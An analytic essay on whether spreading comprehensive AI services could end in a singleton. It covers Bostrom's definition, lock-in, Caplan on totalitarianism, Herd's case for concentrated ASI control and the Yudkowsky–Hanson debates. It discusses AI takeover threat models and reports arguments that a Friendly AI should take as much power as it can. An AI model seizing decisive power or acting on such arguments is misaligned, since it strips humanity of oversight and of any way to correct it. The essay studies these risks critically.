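# Singleton risk: could spreading powerful AI to everyone end in a single controlling agent?

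## What is a singleton, and what is a comprehensive AI service?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that nothing can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to describe one possible outcome of developing very capable machines. People who fear techno-oligarchy, meaning rule by the few people or companies that own or control the most powerful technology, often favour spreading powerful AI widely so that nobody can use it to rule the rest. A company could achieve this spread by offering everyone an AI service that can do almost any task, but everyone might then come to depend on that one system and on the organisation that runs it.

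Whether that dependence could amount to a singleton turns first on what the word requires, and it requires a lot.

### Two powers

The name comes from set theory, in which a singleton is a set with only one member. Bostrom listed two powers that the agency at the top would have:

1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

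An agent must have both powers to be a singleton. The first covers coups and rebellions as well as foreign rivals, and a ruler who defeats them only most of the time does not have it. An agent can have the second power without using it. For example, an agency that lets every town set its own taxes can still have this power, as long as it could set them itself.

On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. For questions about AI in the near future, the relevant domain is Earth.

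### What can and cannot be a singleton

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, but a singleton need not be a government. A superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would also qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that is copied onto a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world.

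Two further forms of singleton have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. The other form is a self-enforcing moral code, which requires followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another easily enough, outsiders do better by joining, so it can spread to everybody. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton.

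He argued that these can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, where all sides would gain from restraint but each has a reason to keep arming. He thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

So a singleton need not be a government (the moral code is not one) or a machine (the republic is not one). People living in it might not notice it. A superintelligent machine could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and be "virtually undetectable" in daily life. A singleton can also be diverse inside. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democracy, which contains many people and groups with conflicting aims, and he allowed that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might choose its goals. *Singleton*, a wiki page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, adds that such diversity would exist only within strict limits. Seeing thousands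 of rival firms, parties and churches is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a singleton. That depends on whether any of them, or all of them together, could displace whatever is at the top.

The concept of a singleton is broad, but the two powers it requires exclude ordinary dominance. Earlier in 2026, for example, OpenAI called its AI assistant ChatGPT "the overwhelming leader in consumer AI" and claimed six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. By these figures, which are the company's own, OpenAI is dominant by any normal standard. Yet Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, reported that people send ChatGPT only about a fifth as many search-like queries as they send Google. And according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), the rival developer Anthropic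 took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, against $10 billion a quarter for OpenAI. OpenAI cannot eliminate either competitor, so it lacks the first power. It also lacks the second, since it pays taxes but does not levy them. Even a company with no competitors would not be a singleton as long as some government could break it up.

The AI Safety Book, a textbook, uses the narrower term "AI singleton" for an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. This is one of the forms of singleton that Bostrom describes, and the one most people picture. His wider definition is more useful for thinking about distribution because it allows the agency at the top to be a company, a state, or many AIs that share the same aims.

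### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

His main evidence is historical. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in one agency. He expected technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to encourage it, while cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on strong central control. A singleton could form suddenly, if an agency gains a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough and uses it to stop others from catching up. It could also form gradually, if public support grows as coordination problems get worse, perhaps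 after a catastrophe, in the way that the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton might then last forever, if its security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. A state of affairs that nobody can reverse for a very long time is usually called lock-in.

The historical trend seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears, because every step produced larger units that still faced rivals of roughly their own size, and the record has no example of a few such units becoming one. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a singleton would arise or what form it would take, so a loose world federation in the year 5000 would confirm it just as well as an AI takeover in the 2030s. Bostrom may still be right, but "more likely true than not" is a considered guess about the very long run and gives little guidance about the next few decades.

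### Services, agents and providers

In AI, a service is a task that a system performs for somebody. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler uses translation as his standard example. The system takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. It might draw on enormous knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate.

An agent is a system that chooses actions across situations in pursuit of goals. OpenAI's "dots" are an example. According to Mediasat, each dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It watches the user's email and calendar for changes the user may have missed, and it has its own remote computer for browsing websites. It can make purchases, but the user has to confirm each payment. The line between agents and services is not sharp, since a company can sell an agent as a service, as OpenAI does with dots. Bostrom's term "agency"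 is also broader than "agent", because it can include a set of shared values, which doesn't choose actions.

The provider is the organisation that trains, runs and updates an AI service and sets its rules. For someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter, the provider is OpenAI.

A comprehensive AI service is a single AI product from one provider that can do nearly every task for nearly everyone, from drafting letters and booking surgery to teaching children and managing warehouses. ChatGPT is at best a partial example, since its 1.2 billion weekly users are about one person in seven. The term is easy to confuse with Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler's name for a model in which general intelligence is a property of a whole economy of separate services, each limited to particular tasks, and not of one agent.

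### How one power might get ahead

A world is unipolar if one power dominates it, and multipolar if it has several powers and none can dominate the others. A unipolar world is not a singleton if the dominant power can lose its place, as a town's only supermarket can lose its customers to a new competitor.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A chess player who is a queen and two rooks ahead usually has something like it, because even the opponent's best play won't change the result. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the setting, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be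 safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one scenario in which the first actor to build superintelligence uses that advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or military force, and so makes its dominance permanent. The same paper questions whether a state that "wins" an AI race could remain internally stable. Under Bostrom's test, a state that has beaten every foreign rival does not yet have the first power if its own generals or engineers can still turn on it. A decisive strategic advantage could therefore lead to a singleton, but may not always do so.

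Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does more of that research. Drexler argued that this loop could run through many separate research tools, with no single agent rewriting itself. With or without such an agent, the loop could turn a modest lead into a large one before others have time to respond. The AI Safety Book therefore lists a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capability, among the factors that make an AI singleton more likely.

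### Access, control, and the ability to build

"Giving AI to everyone" can mean at least three things: giving people access (the ability to use the AI), control (a say in the rules it runs under), or the ability to build such systems or modify existing ones.

These correspond roughly to distinctions in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). Seger and colleagues noticed that AI companies were using one phrase for several goals, so they separated the democratisation of AI use, development, profits and governance. Profits matter for inequality but can be set aside here, because a person can receive a share of them without any power over the technology. Companies sometimes promise more than one of these at once. The paper quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting the benefits of artificial general intelligence, access to it and its governance to be "widely and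 fairly shared".

ChatGPT shows that people can have one of the three without the others. More than a billion people have access to it, but very few of them have any control over it. OpenAI decides who gets which features. It first offered dots only on its Pro plan and some business plans, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December 2026, and, as Mediasat reported, did not say whether people without a subscription would get them. OpenAI also keeps the ability to build. Its terms of use forbid users to modify or copy the service, reverse engineer its models, bypass its restrictions, or use its output to develop competing models. The terms for business customers also restrict reverse engineering and using output to build competitors, so paying more does not change this. Both sets of terms make exceptions where the law protects reverse engineering, and governments can impose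 their own rules on OpenAI. Still, users who dislike how ChatGPT behaves can only complain or leave, because they cannot change the model.

By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and change the model. Stability AI did this with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which anyone who accepts the terms of use may download, alter and build on. Seger and colleagues describe many arrangements between this and full secrecy, such as access through the provider's own servers or downloads with some components missing. They also warn that official restrictions can fail. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them within about a week.

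Even when a developer fully publishes a model, most people still depend on the same few developers for the next one. They can download and alter the published model, but they do not have the computing power to train a large new one.

Real public control over AI also doesn't guarantee wide access, because the public might vote to keep some systems away from most people. Seger and colleagues argue that such a democratic decision should take precedence over wide access. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people need and which someone could repurpose to find new toxins.

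The difference matters when people claim that spreading AI makes a singleton less likely. The AI Safety Book lists decentralisation as a factor against an AI singleton, but it means decentralised development, and it lists a monopoly over development as a factor in favour. Giving a billion more people accounts with one provider does not make development any less concentrated.

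## Why might a single controlling agency be bad, and why might it be good?

With a singleton, as Bostrom put it, "All the eggs are in one basket." If it goes bad, it ruins a whole civilisation, whereas a bad state ruins one country.

A divided world can also repair some of its failures. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Inventions from abroad eventually reach it. Its people can also see that others live better, which gives reformers and revolutionaries a model to copy. In 1989, for example, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary for the richer West Germany, whose television many of them had watched for years. Under a singleton that covers the Earth, people would have no richer country to move to or learn from.

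Bostrom allowed that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger. But those societies would exist only as long as the singleton let them, so if it later turned bad, it could close down the ones that made it look worst.

Bostrom also mentioned two smaller drawbacks. Some types of singleton would be inefficient because they would add another layer of bureaucracy. Creating a singleton by force would also be dangerous, because a nation that tried to subdue others that still had powerful weapons could start the kind of war a singleton is supposed to prevent. He added that trying to stop a singleton from forming can have drawbacks and risks too.

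### Could a bad singleton last forever?

The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century ended or softened within a few decades. If a bad singleton did the same, it would be a catastrophe but not a permanent one. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why those regimes were so short-lived. A totalitarian regime tries to control almost every part of life in order to remake human nature.

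Caplan argued that bad performance did not bring totalitarian regimes down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only by losing a war. Caplan attributed the decline of totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China to succession, because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng let farming become private in all but name, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union fell apart.

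Caplan argues that the ruling parties ended up promoting people who didn't believe in the system because free countries existed nearby. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and some secretly came to doubt the system. A regime could cut off contact, as communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from abroad and fall behind militarily. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no outside world to demoralise its officials and no rival to overtake it if it stagnated.

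He thought technology could also help totalitarian regimes with succession. Brain scans might expose closet sceptics before they rose through the party, and life extension might keep a dictator in office indefinitely. He expected better surveillance of ordinary people to matter less, because totalitarian regimes could already control them.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork, and the evidence behind them is thin, since by his own reckoning the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one data point. Still, the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much he thought the existence of other countries protects against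 this outcome.

Caplan didn't expect a breakthrough in AI to lead to world government. In a reply to Bostrom, he argued that modern communications would stop the first mover from keeping a monopoly for long enough. This argument is weaker if recursive self-improvement can turn a short lead into a decisive one before rivals copy the breakthrough. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, and saw the danger in what it might later become.

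*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the usual causes of a regime's end. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Succession is the easiest obstacle to remove. AI systems do not age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places, so no accident or assassination would destroy them all. It could also use error correction to preserve its founding values exactly, whereas human rulers have had to rely on written laws and loyal heirs. Finnveden and colleagues note that ageing may matter less than Caplan thought, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years without it. But that average includes the many dictators who were overthrown early. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, so the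 average may be a poor guide to how much longer the most secure tyrants would rule if they did not age.

A regime would also be less vulnerable to disloyal staff. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, there would be no staff in those jobs to defect. A popular uprising would then have to defeat the regime without inside help, which would be hopeless if the regime were powerful enough.

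The AI systems' own values might change as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of an AI that still had the original values and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote, or regularly reset the AIs that do routine jobs. If these precautions failed, it could ban the kinds of reasoning that tend to change values, though this would end progress in philosophy.

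They claim only that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are more confident that a regime could preserve its values and defend itself than that it could make its AI systems reliably loyal. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and if nobody solves the problem while AI keeps improving, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge rather than a return to ordinary politics. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate.

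A dictator in one country could have immortal AI advisers and a perfectly loyal AI army while the rest of the world stayed free. The AI would remove the internal threats to the regime, but other countries could still outgrow it, take in its refugees or invade it. A singleton would remove those external threats too, which makes the case for expecting permanent tyranny much stronger.

### Consent and moral mistakes

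A singleton might be objectionable even if it treated everyone well. If one agency can overrule everybody, other people keep their freedom and property only because it lets them. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. This objection is particularly serious if a company or government gains control of the world without asking anyone, since everyone else loses their say at once, even if many later like the results.

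A world republic that people voted for would meet part of the objection. But those who voted against it would have no other country to move to, and neither would their grandchildren, who never voted on it. Existing states have a milder version of this problem, since few people choose where they are born but many can at least try to leave. The objection therefore seems strong against an imposed singleton and much weaker against one that people adopt and can still change.

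Another objection is that if a singleton made today's values permanent, it would also make any mistakes in them permanent. A world constitution from 1750 would probably have protected slavery, and most of its drafters would have seen nothing wrong with that. People today may be making mistakes just as large.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a stable institution could allow change through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and resist all other change. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop somebody else from locking in bad values. This is a reasonable reply, but someone has to decide which routes to approve, and that decision is a value judgement that could be wrong. A singleton might also have a motive to discourage moral reflection if reflection threatened to turn its staff against it.

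### Problems that a divided world may not solve

The first argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Bostrom's first example is arms races, which may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. Arms races are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction.

States sometimes solve such problems by treaty, but a treaty works only if they can detect cheating and respond to it. AI might help. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that nations with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. If such an enforcer had both of the powers that define a singleton, it would be a singleton that rival nations had agreed on.

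Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of doom would become the rationale for a world government, and that unification would be worse than the threats it was meant to stop. He argued that movements have a record of becoming totalitarian when they believe the world faces a grave threat that only great sacrifices can avert. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without drastic action.

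Bostrom's next example is a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who travel from star to star. Each colony grows for a while on local resources and then launches ships towards the next stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, so the first ship to arrive gets it. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

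G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it can spend on ships, C is the cost of each ship, and A is the number of ships it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is above 1, the settlers have growth to spare, so they can leave earlier with fewer resources, or build faster ships that take more resources to make. Some will do so and pull ahead, and the race at the front will continue until G falls to 1. A colony there might launch a thousand ships and lose 999 of them to found one colony further on. Settlers who would rather use their resources to live well fall behind.

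A singleton could prevent this by setting rules before the first ships left. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The waste may be smaller than the title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests. Hanson's model allows for vast regions of unused resources behind the frontier. It also relies on settlers making many short journeys, which gives selection time to favour the fastest. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that settlers who made very long single journeys would pass through few generations, so competition might produce different strategies. The argument matters mainly to people who give great weight to the far future, since no one will launch such ships soon.

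Bostrom imagined extreme inequality arising if a state, a small elite or one person gained a decisive technological advantage and used it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could prevent this and share the benefits more equally. But he noted that the winner in this scenario might also form a singleton. The risk of extreme inequality is therefore a reason to prefer one singleton over another, and it supports creating one only if somebody would otherwise seize the position.

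His last example is harmful evolution. Competition favors whatever survives and spreads, whether or not people value it. If some firms run entirely by AI spent part of their income on things people enjoy while others reinvested all of it, the firms that reinvested would grow faster and eventually own almost everything, even if nobody wanted that. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance by taxing reinvestment. An ordinary government can do this within its borders, but firms and capital may then move to a country that doesn't.

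### Ten states or one

Suppose the world contains ten independent states of equal size, each with a 10% chance of turning permanently bad. The chance that all ten do so is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If there is a single world state with the same risk, the chance of losing everything is 10%.

The expected loss is the same in both cases. On average one of the ten states turns bad, so the divided world loses a tenth of its value, and a 10% chance of losing the whole world is also an expected loss of a tenth. Dividing the world makes total failure almost impossible, but it makes some loss more likely, since the chance that at least one of the ten states fails is about 65%.

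Now suppose that the divided world also has a 15% chance of destroying itself, perhaps through an arms race. If it survives, 90% of it is good on average, so its expected value is 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, compared with 90% for the world state. Its chance of losing everything rises to about 15%, above the world state's 10%.

The table shows what happens under some other assumptions. Each row after the second keeps the 15% risk and changes one more thing.

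| Assumption | Divided world: expected good | Divided world: chance of losing everything | World state: expected good | World state: chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has a 10% chance of failing | 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 10% |
| The divided world may also destroy itself (15%) | 76.5% | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| Other states rescue half of the failed ones | 80.8% | 15% | 90% | 10% |
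| The world state has a 25% chance of failing | 76.5% | 15% | 75% | 25% |
| Creating the world state has a 15% chance of destroying everything | 76.5% | 15% | 76.5% | 23.5% |

The result depends less on the size of the 15% risk of self-destruction than on the assumption that a world state and an ordinary state are equally likely to fail. If a world state is no more likely to fail, any risk of self-destruction gives it the higher expected value. But the divided world does better once the world state's chance of failure goes above 23.5%. Caplan estimated a 25% chance of long-lasting totalitarianism in a world with only one country, and a world state could also go bad in other ways.

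The one-in-ten-billion figure depends on the states failing independently. Real states don't, because they conquer their neighbours and copy each other's ideologies. If all ten always failed together, the divided world would have a 10% chance of total failure even without a war, although its expected value would not change.

The example also assumes that losing ten states is ten times as bad as losing one. Someone who mainly wants at least one free society to survive would reject that and far prefer the original divided world to the world state, because a free society would almost certainly survive somewhere in it. But if the divided world also has a 15% chance of destroying itself, even this person should prefer the world state, unless that state is harder to keep free than an ordinary one or dangerous to create.

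### Would secure power make rulers better?

Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that "secure power probably purifies". Most people would expect nearly the opposite, that a world ruler would be more likely to turn bad than the leader of an ordinary country, because power corrupts. Herd has in mind one person, or a small group, whose artificial superintelligence (ASI) obeys them and has no rivals. He thinks this may be the least bad practical option, partly because he considers wide distribution of such AI more dangerous.

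He starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than ill, even if only slightly. He then argues that rulers have behaved badly because of their circumstances. They had to fight for power and might die if they lost it. They took wealth from their subjects because they had no better way to get it. Their advisers also lied to them. Under Khrushchev, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

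Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow them, the AI would tell them the truth, and they could make everyone rich at almost no cost to themselves. He expects most such rulers to become better people over decades or centuries of safety, criticism and good advice. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a horrible one at 1–10%, with large uncertainty.

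Herd's point about incompetence is plausible. Many of the deaths under Stalin and Mao came from famines, and accurate advice might have prevented some of those deaths if the rulers had wanted to prevent them. The evidence that security improves a ruler's character is much weaker. Herd says the psychological literature supports this claim only indirectly, and that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, comes from asking two AI models.

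A commenter on the essay objected that Herd had excused cruelty by finding a motive for it. The commenter argued that bad people ordinarily hurt others for profit or pleasure, and that someone willing to do so for a small gain is not good underneath. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could outproduce everyone else, and that his argument requires only that the ruler have slightly more empathy than sadism.

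Some historical cases also seem to count against Herd's claim. Stalin and Mao were among the most secure rulers of the last century, and according to Caplan, their rule was safest when their subjects were suffering most. Leopold II was king of the Belgians, who had a constitution and a parliament, but he personally owned the Congo, whose people had neither. He treated the Congolese, who could not resist him, far worse than the Belgians. Herd attributes Leopold's cruelty in the Congo to greed for rubber, and argues that no past ruler had fully secure power because they all could still die or suffer. That may be right, but it means that no historical case can count strongly for or against his claim.

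A ruler who had everything might also never reflect on morality. Comfort can make people complacent, and an obedient AI would flatter its owner as readily as it would criticize them, if asked. Herd accepts that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and commit further to bad decisions. He expects honest advice and curiosity to prevail eventually, but this is hard to assess because the process might take centuries.

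Even if Herd is right about what security does to people, someone would first have to win control. He agrees that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and that security would not improve a truly horrible person. His 1–10% estimate is for the people he thinks most likely to gain control, so it partly accounts for this, but it leaves out the harm they might do to each other and everyone else while competing. He would rather slow or pause the development of such AI, if that is possible, than hand it to anyone.

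## Did early AI safety discussion aim to avoid a singleton?

Some of the first writers on AI safety were trying to prevent a singleton. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote several of the earliest detailed plans for a safe superintelligence, expected one to form and wanted to make sure it was a good one. Hanson objected mainly to the war that someone might start to create one. The founders of OpenAI wrote privately about preventing a dictatorship, but it is unclear from their emails whether they would have accepted a singleton without a dictator.

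### One operating system for the Solar System

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out how to build an AI that would stay benevolent, or "Friendly", while it rewrote its own code. He thought humanity's future would very probably come under the control of some self-modifying AI, because building one was the easiest way to exceed human intelligence. A Friendly AI would therefore have to judge how much power it should take.

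He himself thought it should become as intelligent and powerful as it could, as fast as it could. He argued that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that there is no reason to expect the same tendency in minds in general. He said his conclusion depended strictly on this claim. The claim fits a mind designed from scratch better than it fits today's language models, which learn from human writing, much of it by and about people who wanted power. The argument also covers only corruption by power, and an AI that had the wrong goals from the start could do terrible things with power without being corrupted by it.

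Yudkowsky expected the AI to bring about the Sysop Scenario, in which a single operating system runs the Solar System and later all of human space. People could live more or less as they liked, but the system would stop them from attacking or enslaving anyone. Someone who hated interference might not notice it until they tried to turn their own matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. The system would have both powers in Bostrom's definition, though it would rarely use them.

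He got there by thinking about the alternative. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people live as software in many independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky imagined that every new superintelligent AI founded a polis with its own rules, and saw trouble whichever way military technology turned out:

1. If attackers can beat defenders, the arrangement lasts until somebody builds an aggressive AI, which swallows everyone without strong enough defences. He compared this to turning over cards from a deck until the ace of spades comes up.
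2. If defenders can beat attackers, the ruler of a polis can create and torture trillions of people, and nobody outside can get in to stop it.

The first problem gets worse as the number of AIs grows. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of getting through 100 of them safely would be about 37%, and through 500, below 1%. This assumes that earlier good AIs would not join forces against an aggressor. But if they would always do so, and nobody could break up their alliance, they would already be close to being a singleton.

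Yudkowsky predicted that a good AI would choose the Sysop arrangement, but he didn't think programmers should build it in. If no single entity could be trusted with power, or if relying on only one were unsafe, a Friendly AI would have to set up several independent civilisations instead. He doubted that either was true, but he treated both as questions of fact that the AI could answer better than he could.

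Other people were already considering a balance of power. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists Friendly AI and "balancing superagents or institutions" as early approaches to the problem. Anders Sandberg proposed the balancing approach in 2001.

### What would stop the programmers from ruling?

A system that can overrule everyone might serve the handful of programmers who created it. Yudkowsky gave his main answer to this worry in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He used "volition" to mean what a person would want if they understood the situation. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so his volition is to get box B.

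Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. He called this an initial dynamic, a starting procedure that people could use to choose something else, such as a different AI, a legislature or a constitution. If people turned out not to want their extrapolated wishes carried out, the system would shut itself down.

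He considered giving each person an AI that followed that person's wishes alone, but rejected it as a starting point. The programmers would have to write rules for how these AIs dealt with one another, and nobody could correct those rules later because there would be no collective procedure for changing them. A collective system could decide to split into individual ones, but he saw no way for the individual ones to become a collective again. He therefore objected to handing out power at the beginning because it could not be undone, which is also an objection others make to singletons.

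He proposed safeguards against the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks." He thought their wishes should count for no more than anyone else's. They could refuse to start the system or switch it off before the final launch, but they could not adjust it to get results they liked. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another design. He thought they should get only about three attempts, because people who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

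Yudkowsky defended this restraint by imagining that the programmers belonged to al-Qaeda and were brilliant, sincere and afraid of making a mistake. Advising them to adopt American values would be useless, because they would refuse. The best advice they might take would be to distrust their present beliefs and include the whole world. He concluded that he should take the same advice.

For the same reason, he refused to write in a bill of rights. If he set down ten rights, he said, he would get at least three wrong. Without one, however, a majority might mistreat everyone else. He admitted that his design did not rule out 80% of humanity turning out to be selfish even on reflection and voting to disenfranchise the other 20%. The Last Judge could veto it, but that would leave a great deal to one person's judgement.

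These measures restrain only programmers who want to be restrained. Somebody who could build such a system could also leave most of humanity out of it, and the plan includes no outside body to stop them. Yudkowsky worried more about carelessness. He thought a reckless project was far more likely to kill everyone by accident than to enslave them on purpose, because it would be so hard to control a superintelligence well enough to rule through it. That priority was reasonable if control was as hard as he believed, but if it turns out to be easier, the makers' intentions matter much more, and their promise not to abuse their position is weak protection.

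### Total war or endless deterrence

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Dai and Crowley describe the exchange as long-awaited in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Most of the exchange was about how fast AI would improve, but at the end of November Yudkowsky and Hanson turned to singletons.

Hanson opened with a post called *Total Tech Wars*, which described how people behave when they believe that the other side is committed to total victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They refuse to cooperate, suppress dissent at home, give up luxuries, and put everything into growing and fighting. Hanson was horrified by talk that might encourage people to see AI this way.

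Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton. Whether it does so, and what it does next, depends on its goals. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would use up everything, including the atoms in people's bodies. But he thought other possible minds could hold the same power without killing people, telling them how to live, or secretly meddling in their lives.

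He also argued that a world of many powers would be worse. "For me," he wrote, "the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent." If many agents could each attack the others, they would have to keep spending enormous resources on defence and deterrence. They would also race to grab the resources of space, as in Hanson's own model of colonisation. He reused his example of the torturer with an impregnable polis, this time imagining a serial killer's descendant who owns a computer the size of a solar system. Yudkowsky thought a good future required, "if not a singleton", at least some rules that held everywhere.

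He held this view even assuming that no AI could improve fast enough to take over. In that case, he said, he would want human minds running on computers to set up a central operating system under majority vote. So he did not favour a singleton merely because he thought one was inevitable.

Hanson's reply in the comments was milder than his first post. He agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind it was, but he worried about the conflict on the way there. He argued that if a group announces it is building an AI to take over the world, that sounds like a declaration of war on everybody else.

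Yudkowsky denied this. He said that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone. Hanson replied that someone who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, but the ant might, and that a person who announced the plan and badly underestimated the ant could get hurt. Hanson seems to have been right, at least about how people would react, because people who hear that a project plans to take control cannot check that its members mean well.

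The most complete rejection of singletons came from a commenter who said he would rather have rival powers, with many casualties, than any singleton he could think of. He feared even a democratic one, because he expected a tyrant to eventually take it over permanently. He cited Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt. Yudkowsky replied, "Acton is for humans," but admitted that trusting the humans who set the AI up was not simple. This was a large concession, because the commenter had also asked why anyone should trust the people who write the first constitution.

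Another commenter thought a hundred concerned neighbours could easily stop the torturer by pointing giant lasers at him. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since nobody outside a star system could see minds being tortured inside it. The commenter said a healthy society could demand verifiable accounts of how people used their resources.

A third participant pointed out that a shared moral code with this kind of enforcement would count as a singleton on Bostrom's definition. The commenter replied that in that case we already live in a singleton, and nobody objects to keeping it. He went too far, because the morality people share today doesn't stop states from invading each other. Still, part of the disagreement was about the word "singleton", since people who reject singletons usually have a ruler in mind, while some who defend them would settle for a few rules that nobody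 can escape.

The same participant also argued from moral uncertainty that people who don't know what is right should prefer mistakes they can reverse. On this view, a singleton is the safer choice because it can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back a wave of interstellar colonists. The argument works only if the singleton would be willing to dissolve itself, and a tyrant could do so but presumably never would.

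### Could one project outrun the world?

Much of the argument was about how quickly an AI could improve. In *Stuck In Throat*, posted the same day as Yudkowsky's reply, Hanson summarised the scenario he was being asked to accept. In it, a crude AI improves itself quietly for a while, then goes from well below human ability to far above it in less than a week, and can take over the world before anyone has time to respond.

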